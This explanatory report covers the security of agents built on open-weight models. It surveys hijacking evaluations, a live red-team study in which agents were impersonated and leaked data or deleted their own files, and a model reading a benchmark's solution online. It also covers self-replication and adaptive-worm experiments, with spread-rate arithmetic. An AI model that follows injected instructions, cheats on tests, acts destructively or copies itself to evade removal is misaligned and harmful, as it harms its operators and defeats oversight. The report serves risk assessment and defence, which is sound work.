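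This is called agent hijacking, and CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces it to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A harness can label the newsletter as outside material, but the label is only more text for the model to interpret. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) consider this weakness a structural feature of agents built on language models rather than a fixable bug.

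A self-hosted agent has fewer defences against attacks. A company that hosts a model can run separate filters over the text going in and out, and when it discovers a new attack on one customer, it can protect the others. Those filters don't come with the weights, so an operator who wants filters has to install and maintain them.

The other usual defence is to have a person approve each action. That person would probably question the lemons, but an unattended agent runs without one. That leaves the limits that the harness and the sandbox enforce. An agent with no means of sending money can't send any, even if someone persuades it to try.

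### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI first developed its hijacking tests on a closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services from ETH Zurich, in which each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task hidden in the data. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, and the best of those worked 81 per cent of the time. A model's resistance to well-known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist attacks written for it.

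Repeated attempts also help an attacker. On a set of five malicious tasks, CAISI succeeded 57 per cent of the time with one attempt at each task and 80 per cent with 25. As with ordinary tasks, the attempts were not independent, and the agent must have resisted some of the tasks nearly every time. CAISI often succeeded in getting the agent to download and run a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the computer.

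Open weights probably make it easier to prepare an attack on an agent. An attacker who knows which model the agent uses can download the same one and practise on it without a provider noticing the failed attempts.

CAISI published its first hijacking results for Chinese open-weight models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested. The three included V3.1, whose heavier training on tool use evidently hadn't made it harder to hijack.

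When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it reported on the model's capabilities, censorship and popularity, but not on hijacking. The next relevant result, from July 2026, is for GLM-5.2.

For that evaluation, CAISI used its own private test, HijackEval. The agent works in a simulated office, where CAISI hides attacks in invented emails, calendar events and documents. Four attacker tasks and these three hiding places made 12 combinations. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on a separate set of scenarios, picked the one that worked best against the model, and used it in the real test. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

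CAISI also ran an automated system that kept writing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This part of the test covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models.

The open models also ran without added filters, as they would on a self-hoster's machine, while the closed ones had their developers' safeguards switched on. That is a fair comparison of what users actually get, but some of the closed models' advantage may come from the filters rather than the models. If so, a self-hoster could recover part of it by adding filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits per parameter, so the result may not hold for a copy compressed to four, and it doesn't show how the much smaller models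 that fit on a graphics card would behave.

Still, GLM-5.2's result looks like real progress since R1-0528, though it doesn't mean the problem is close to solved, even for closed models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. One success is easy to get in that many attempts, and success rates differed sharply between models. More capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, though not the other way round, so an attack developed against a well-defended closed model may also threaten open ones.

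### Live agents under attack

Simulated offices leave out much of what a real agent has to deal with, such as people who lie about who they are. Around February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and memory files, as well as access to a group chat. The agents could run any command. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

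Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The Kimi agents used Moonshot's own service, so they were not strictly self-hosted.

In the most elaborate hijacking, a researcher proposed that Ash help write a constitution for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. A filter would have found nothing wrong with the document on the first day, but the researcher could still edit it and later added "holidays" on which special rules applied. On one of them, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed those people from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

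In another simple attack, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the trick in the channel where they had already been talking, because the account number was wrong. But in a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then followed instructions to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and hand over administrative access.

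The Kimi agents also gave away private information. Jarvis refused to reveal the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number and bank details included. Ash gave someone who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the contents of nine of them.

Sometimes the agents did damage while trying to help. A researcher who had told Ash a secret wanted the email containing it deleted, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher twice approved a more drastic step, Ash wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. On another occasion, a researcher asked Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using only about 60,000 tokens, roughly what a model writes in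 a single ordinary task. Arguably, Ash did worse when it was simply asked to monitor a file, because it left two programs running on the server with nothing to stop them.

The Claude agents had similar failures. Mira ran commands for people other than its owner, and one researcher overwhelmed the Claude agents' email server with ten large attachments. The Kimi agents also resisted some attacks. Jarvis had already leaked the bank details, but it refused to change the account number in the stored email.

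The study can't show how often any of this would happen, because the researchers were looking for failures, not estimating rates, and OpenClaw's scheduling features were faulty for part of the time. People also started most of the agents' actions. Even when told to work independently, the agents rarely used the scheduling tools to continue on their own, and usually asked for more instructions. As of early 2026, an agent running on K2.5 with full access to a computer was easy to divert and not very independent.

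Having an owner nearby made a great difference. One researcher made the agent Ash apologise for a real breach of privacy, then used its apologies to extract bigger and bigger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. The owner ended this with one message telling Ash it could stay, which an unattended agent would not have received until its owner came back.

Self-hosting does prevent Moonshot's service from interrupting the agent. When Quinn began to answer questions about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the service repeatedly cut it off with an "unknown error". A self-hosted copy still has whatever Moonshot trained into the model.

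### Shortcuts that nobody suggested

Agents also act in unintended ways when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had cheated on a cybersecurity test. According to the company's account, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), K3 was supposed to solve a security puzzle inside a sandbox. It examined its network connection, found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official files and read the solution.

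K3 reached GitHub through a connection that was already available, so headlines saying that it had broken out of its sandbox were misleading. Frontier clarified that the sandbox blocked most websites, but that GitHub was on a list of sites left open for installing software. Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, a free tool from UK AISI, and the two organisations disagreed about who was at fault. According to Insurance Journal (2026), UK AISI had no part in the test and blamed the way Frontier had configured the tool. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier said it had not intentionally allowed internet access. These accounts are compatible, since Frontier left the connection open by mistake.

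Other models have behaved similarly or worse, which makes it hard to accept the view of Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, that the incident is a sign that K3 lacks their internal guardrails. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), UK AISI found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, which it defines as doing something prohibited or outside the task's scope to reach the goal. Some closed models had gone much further than K3 that summer and broken into outside companies' systems. Singer's better point is that anyone can already download K3, whereas some of those closed models were still experimental.

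More capable models seem to cheat more successfully. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old test logs for agents that had looked up answers online. On one set of security puzzles, it found three cases by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the DeepSeek and Qwen models it checked. But all the models, including the open ones, had tried to guess answers without solving the puzzles. The open models of 2025 were probably just worse at finding answers, not more honest. By mid-2026 open models had caught up, since GLM-5.2 also downloaded finished solutions during its training.

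Looking up a solution on GitHub is sensible in most programming jobs. It was cheating here only because it broke a rule that Frontier had in mind and believed the sandbox was enforcing. Operators of unattended agents can easily make the same mistake of assuming that a sandbox enforces their rules. Frontier recommends blocking all network access by default, allowing only what the task needs, and checking the agent's commands and network traffic as well as its final answer.

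### What the models refuse to do

A model's own refusals are the only safeguard that an operator downloads with the weights. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 did far worse in 2025. According to NIST, it answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

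But when CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to carry out ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on flawed software, the model refused none of them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. The 30 questions stated a malicious purpose, whereas defenders may have good reasons to develop an attack, such as finding out how serious a flaw is. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems partly because the model didn't refuse to handle attack code.

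Whether GLM-5.2 refused these requests seems to have depended largely on how they looked. Jarvis behaved similarly when it withheld a Social Security number and then provided the email containing it. Refusals based on appearance are a poor defence against hijacking, because an attacker can usually make a harmful instruction look routine.

People who download a model can also remove its refusals. CAISI tested only unmodified models, so a determined user could get the models to do at least as much as its results show.

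### Who else can steer the agent

The risk of hijacking makes an agent less dependable than its test scores suggest, because a benchmark such as DeepSWE measures how often an agent finishes a job when nobody is interfering. An agent that reads email from strangers is exposed to interference, and its operator can make it safer only by limiting what it reads or what it can do, which also makes it less useful. Such limits barely affect a coding agent in a sealed sandbox, but a personal assistant that can't read incoming email or send replies can't do most of its job.

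The same weakness gives outsiders some influence over an agent that no provider can switch off. The researcher who used the name of Ash's owner got it to accept an order to shut down without ever having access to its server. Someone trying to stop a self-hosted agent that was causing harm might be able to do the same by sending it an email or editing a web page it reads. This would be very unreliable, since the attempt might fail and the agent's operator could restart it. A criminal could also use the same weakness to take over the agent. As developers make their models harder to hijack, as Zhipu seems to have done with GLM-5.2, their agents will become more dependable for their operators and harder for outsiders to stop.

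## Tests of agents that attack, copy and sustain themselves

A self-sustaining agent must pay for computing power or get it free, put a working copy of itself on another machine, and survive accidents and attempts to remove it. METR described such agents in 2024 under the name rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's idea as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown by themselves.

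In 2025, UK AISI's *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested five leading models on 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting the model up on new hardware, and staying there. None of the models could complete the whole process, although they were improving at parts of it. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. This threshold is low, since a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it.

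An agent built on an open-weight model does not have to steal its weights, so it faces only three of these four obstacles.

### Palisade's copying experiment

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran more than 1,000 tests of whether an agent could break into a server and leave a working copy of itself there. In an earlier experiment, Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but it already had access to the second machine.

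The researchers gave the agent the plan in a single prompt, which named the target and told the agent to break in, obtain login details, and start a second agent to install the model and its harness on the server. The second agent gave the open models a fresh context for the long job of copying. Some prompts presented the task as a security contest or a safety evaluation. The researchers switched off the harness's permission requests and did not intervene during a run.

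They also made the break-in easy. Each target ran a web application with one simple flaw and no firewall or monitoring, and an intruder could find the login details inside it. Each target also had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Attempts | Took control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
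| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 36 | 100% | 6% |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62 per cent of the time, so it left a working copy in only 7 per cent of all its runs. Qwen3.6-27B, running on one A100 GPU, left a copy as often as the closed GPT-5.4 did, but it made so few attempts that its true rate could be between about 22 and 47 per cent.

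Claude models can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The agent Opus 4.6 left behind was therefore much weaker than Opus itself. Its 81 per cent result suggests what a future open model might manage, but doesn't show Opus reproducing.

Opus 4 took control of the server every time but almost never got a copy running. The improvement between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came entirely from the later steps of transferring a very large file, installing the serving program and getting it to start. Qwen3.6-27B failed to take control in 20 of its 48 attempts, and in another 11 it copied the weights but couldn't get the serving program running. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after a model took control to full context windows and transfers that timed out. A better harness could probably prevent some of these failures.

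### Four countries in under three hours

Palisade next tested whether the copies could copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at a second server and 6 per cent at a third. Each server had a different flaw, so the lower rates don't mean the copies had become less capable. For most of these runs, the researchers saved the state of a successful copy and restarted it themselves.

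In one demonstration, Palisade started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States, installed a copy of itself there and gave the copy the original prompt. The American copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened until Palisade stopped the chain. The last copy was working and could have continued.

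The agents did not have to find their own targets, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next server. If each step had the 33 per cent chance of success that Qwen3.6-27B had on the first server, a chain of three would succeed less than 4 per cent of the time. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but a single run is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

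Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves without being told to when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. They also report that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as the success rate it measured for self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Whether agents copy themselves spontaneously matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, since anyone can download an open-weight model and tell it to copy itself.

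### How many attempts a copy needs

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. The same calculation works for agents:

R = p × n

Here p is the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, and n is the number of attempts an agent makes before somebody removes it. The number of agents tends to grow if R is above 1 and to shrink if R is below 1.

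Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, so p is one third. With three attempts, R is exactly 1, so a copy needs at least four to leave more than one successor on average. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would need six attempts at its success rate on the first server and 16 at its rate on the third. Opus 4.6 would need two.

If each agent makes four attempts, R is 1.33, and one agent would become about 18 on average after ten generations. However, each agent has a 20 per cent chance of failing all four attempts. Because this can happen in any generation, about 43 per cent of these populations would die out even though R is above 1.

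Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so four attempts would take roughly two to four hours. Air and colleagues contrast this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder. If it never ran out of servers like Palisade's, an agent making one attempt an hour could make 240 attempts in ten days and leave 80 copies.

On a real network, p would be much lower. Most servers have no GPU that can hold the model, and many of the rest are better defended than a practice target. The agent would also have to find suitable machines, which Air and colleagues consider the most likely bottleneck. If only one machine in a hundred were suitable, p would fall to a third of 1 per cent, and a copy would need more than 300 attempts. At an hour each, the attempts would take over 12 days, although an agent could presumably give up on an unsuitable machine much sooner.

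Fewer targets also remain as copies take them over, and every failed attempt is another chance for someone to notice. Repeated attempts on the same server are not independent, so they are less useful than the formula implies. On the other hand, Palisade used ordinary programming harnesses and did not train any of the models for the task, so the models could do better with specialized harnesses or training.

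### A worm that thinks on stolen hardware

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they used stopped them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that used an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine it reached. The model was from 2025, fit on a single 80 GB GPU and had no extra training.

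The researchers, most of them in Toronto, released it 15 times on a sealed network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. With the help of published descriptions, it also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

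Only 44 per cent of the model's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures were due to faulty code it had written. But a worm has to succeed only once on each machine, so the relevant measure is pass@k, not pass^k. Copies of the worm kept attacking difficult machines until one copy got in. An agent too unreliable for office work can therefore still spread, provided that failed attempts have no consequences for it.

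Every machine on the network had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm infected new machines at a steady rate and then slowed, without the accelerating growth that a high reproduction number would produce.

The worm also depended heavily on a harness that people had written. The model kept making mistakes when it had to install itself, so Guan and colleagues gave it tools for that step. With these tools, it copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it controlled.

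The worm was designed to run its model on its victims' GPUs, with infected machines that lacked a GPU sending their requests to infected machines that had one. It would then need neither an AI company nor a budget. In the main runs, however, the researchers used their own pool of GPUs to save hardware. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up its model on a newly captured GPU in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. The worm also started with access to a model running outside the network.

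*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. That is fair, since Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have concealed the worm or made it harder to remove. The paper also says that the usual defences, such as dividing a network into separate parts, isolating infected machines and fixing known flaws, would still block the routes the worm uses to spread.

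### Television boxes

A worm that needs data-centre GPUs can spread to few machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether a worm could run on cheap household devices instead. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has some interest in open ones being seen as dangerous, but their results are modest enough to be believable.

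The open model Gemma 4 26B has been run on 15 off-brand Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each, with the model divided among them. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, a task that requires 50,000 tokens of output would take a day and a half, excluding the time to process prompts, compared with about 15 minutes on an RTX 5090.

People set up that model by hand. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 had to spread a model across eight simulated Android devices that were made easy to break into. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. It installed Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, because GLM-5.2 itself is far too large for such devices. As with Opus 4.6 in Palisade's test, the installed model was less capable than the agent, and it would be unlikely to do the same on its own.

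Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to complete the whole sequence. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that models of up to 30 billion parameters would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already completed a whole sequence in May, but it was installing itself on a standard GPU server, which the serving software is designed for, and it split the work between two agents.

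Such a worm would spread slowly, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. Criminals have already taken over more than two million devices, mostly television boxes, in a network called Kimwolf. That many devices would provide about as much computing power as 40 H100s, which anyone could rent for about $115 an hour at November's prices. Household devices are therefore a poor source of computing power for an attacker with money, but no single company can switch them all off.

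### Attacks on harder targets

How far these agents could spread depends on what they can break into. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack requires 32 steps from the first foothold to the final goal and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Strongest US models (closed) | 28.5 |
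| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

K3 completed the path in one of ten attempts, while two closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do, not what a customer could get them to do. With only one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent.

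The network had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure a path existed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it access and tells it to.

K3 did much worse against up-to-date software. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent for partial progress and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But K3 never ran code of its choice, which gives an attacker control, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. An agent built on K3 would probably have to look for machines with old flaws or careless settings, of which there are many.

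UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and CAISI reached the same conclusion from its own tests. On longer tests in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

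These estimates may be slightly unfair to open models. UK AISI acknowledges it did not tune its set-up for them. Every model also had the same limit of 100 million tokens per run on the simulated network, although a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore cover about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model.

More tokens might not have helped much, though. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then got stuck at step 11. When UK AISI raised the token limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the closed model that best matched each open model stayed the same.

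Closed models made an unusually large advance in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match them. A lag of four to seven months would mean open models catching up between August and November. K3 was still well behind in July.

### What criminals can do with the weights

A criminal running an open-weight model doesn't need it to sustain itself, because they can pay for the server and restart the agent when it fails. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, as saying that attackers can download GLM-5.2 and use it to write fraudulent emails and scripts. Previously, they had to buy specialised criminal models, stolen access keys or prompts that bypassed a closed model's refusals.

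Attackers need skill as well as access to a model. Axios also reports that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found in real attacks by June was not very good, and that few attackers had the skill to use AI on a large scale. Guan and colleagues cite a more serious case that Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic could cut off that agent, but nobody could cut off an equally capable agent running on a self-hosted model.

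### Earning the rent

The copying experiments did not test whether an agent can pay for its own computing power. Palisade provided the servers, and the worm in Toronto used its victims' computing power. An agent running on stolen hardware pays nothing but may lose access at any time. Renting is safer, but the agent then needs an income, a way to pay and an account that the hosting company doesn't close.

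Rent is low for a small model. A busy agent on a rented RTX 5090 has to earn only about 22 cents per task to cover it, but customers can get the same work from a hosted model for about 18 cents. An agent that sells its labour would therefore lose money unless it offered something more than the hosted model does. It might, for example, find customers who don't know how to run an agent, but then it would have to be good at business as well as at the work.

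Vending-Bench 2 gives some idea of whether open models can earn enough to pay for their own servers. GLM-5.2 made a profit of about $7,800 running a vending machine for a simulated year. If it needs the same eight H100s as GLM-5, renting its server would cost about $200,000 a year, or the profit from about 26 such machines.

One server could probably handle that many shops, since each needs only two or three tokens per second on average over the year. But in the simulation, no person has to refill the machine, the customers and suppliers are programs, and the agent is given starting money and a means of paying. Success suggests that an open model can manage a small budget for a long time, which is part of what a self-sustaining agent needs, but it is weak evidence that the agent could open an account, attract paying customers and keep a hosting company satisfied.

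An agent might earn more from fraud than from honest work, and open models can clearly help with fraud. But the agent would have to use the money to buy computing power without losing its accounts, and neither Palisade's experiment nor the worm experiment tested that.

### Copying and survival

Running for an hour does not show that a copy can survive attempts to remove it. Palisade's chain ran for less than three hours. The worm ran for seven days, but nobody tried to remove it. Guan and colleagues designed its copies to take over from one another when a machine disappears. This should help with ordinary faults, but defenders could still stop the worm by finding several points of failure at once.

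Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that the size of current large models would make it easy to detect them spreading. Air and colleagues are less confident. An agent that copies Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has to move about 119 GB and then keep a GPU busy, but companies that work with AI do both every day. Palisade's agents also transferred the weights in several ways, so there was no fixed pattern to look for.

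Both may be right about different machines. The owner of an expensive GPU server has a reason to monitor who is using it. Hardly anyone monitors a television box, but such a device would be of little use to a worm. Stanciuc notes that a worm could be detected on household devices too, because internet providers could notice large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate, and could then cut off the infected customers.

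Hintze also points out that a model which copies its weights exactly can't evolve, because every copy is the same. The copies would share every weakness, so a defence that works against one should work against the rest. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the text it is given. Zhou and Freeman gave each generation of Qwen3.5-9B the notes that earlier ones had written about their failures. The share of unfamiliar devices on which it could set up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, according to 华尔街见闻. Access to advice from Claude Opus 4.8 made no difference, apparently because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions. Copies with identical weights could therefore still get better at spreading, though nobody has tested whether such notes would also help them avoid removal.

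If defenders keep the reproduction number below 1, the population eventually dies out, even if they don't find every copy. Against an agent with Palisade's 33 per cent success rate, that means removing the average copy before its third attempt, or within about three hours. Few companies could react that fast. They could more easily lower the success rate by fixing known flaws and changing default passwords. If it fell to 1 per cent, a copy would need more than 100 attempts to replace itself, and defenders would have days instead of hours.
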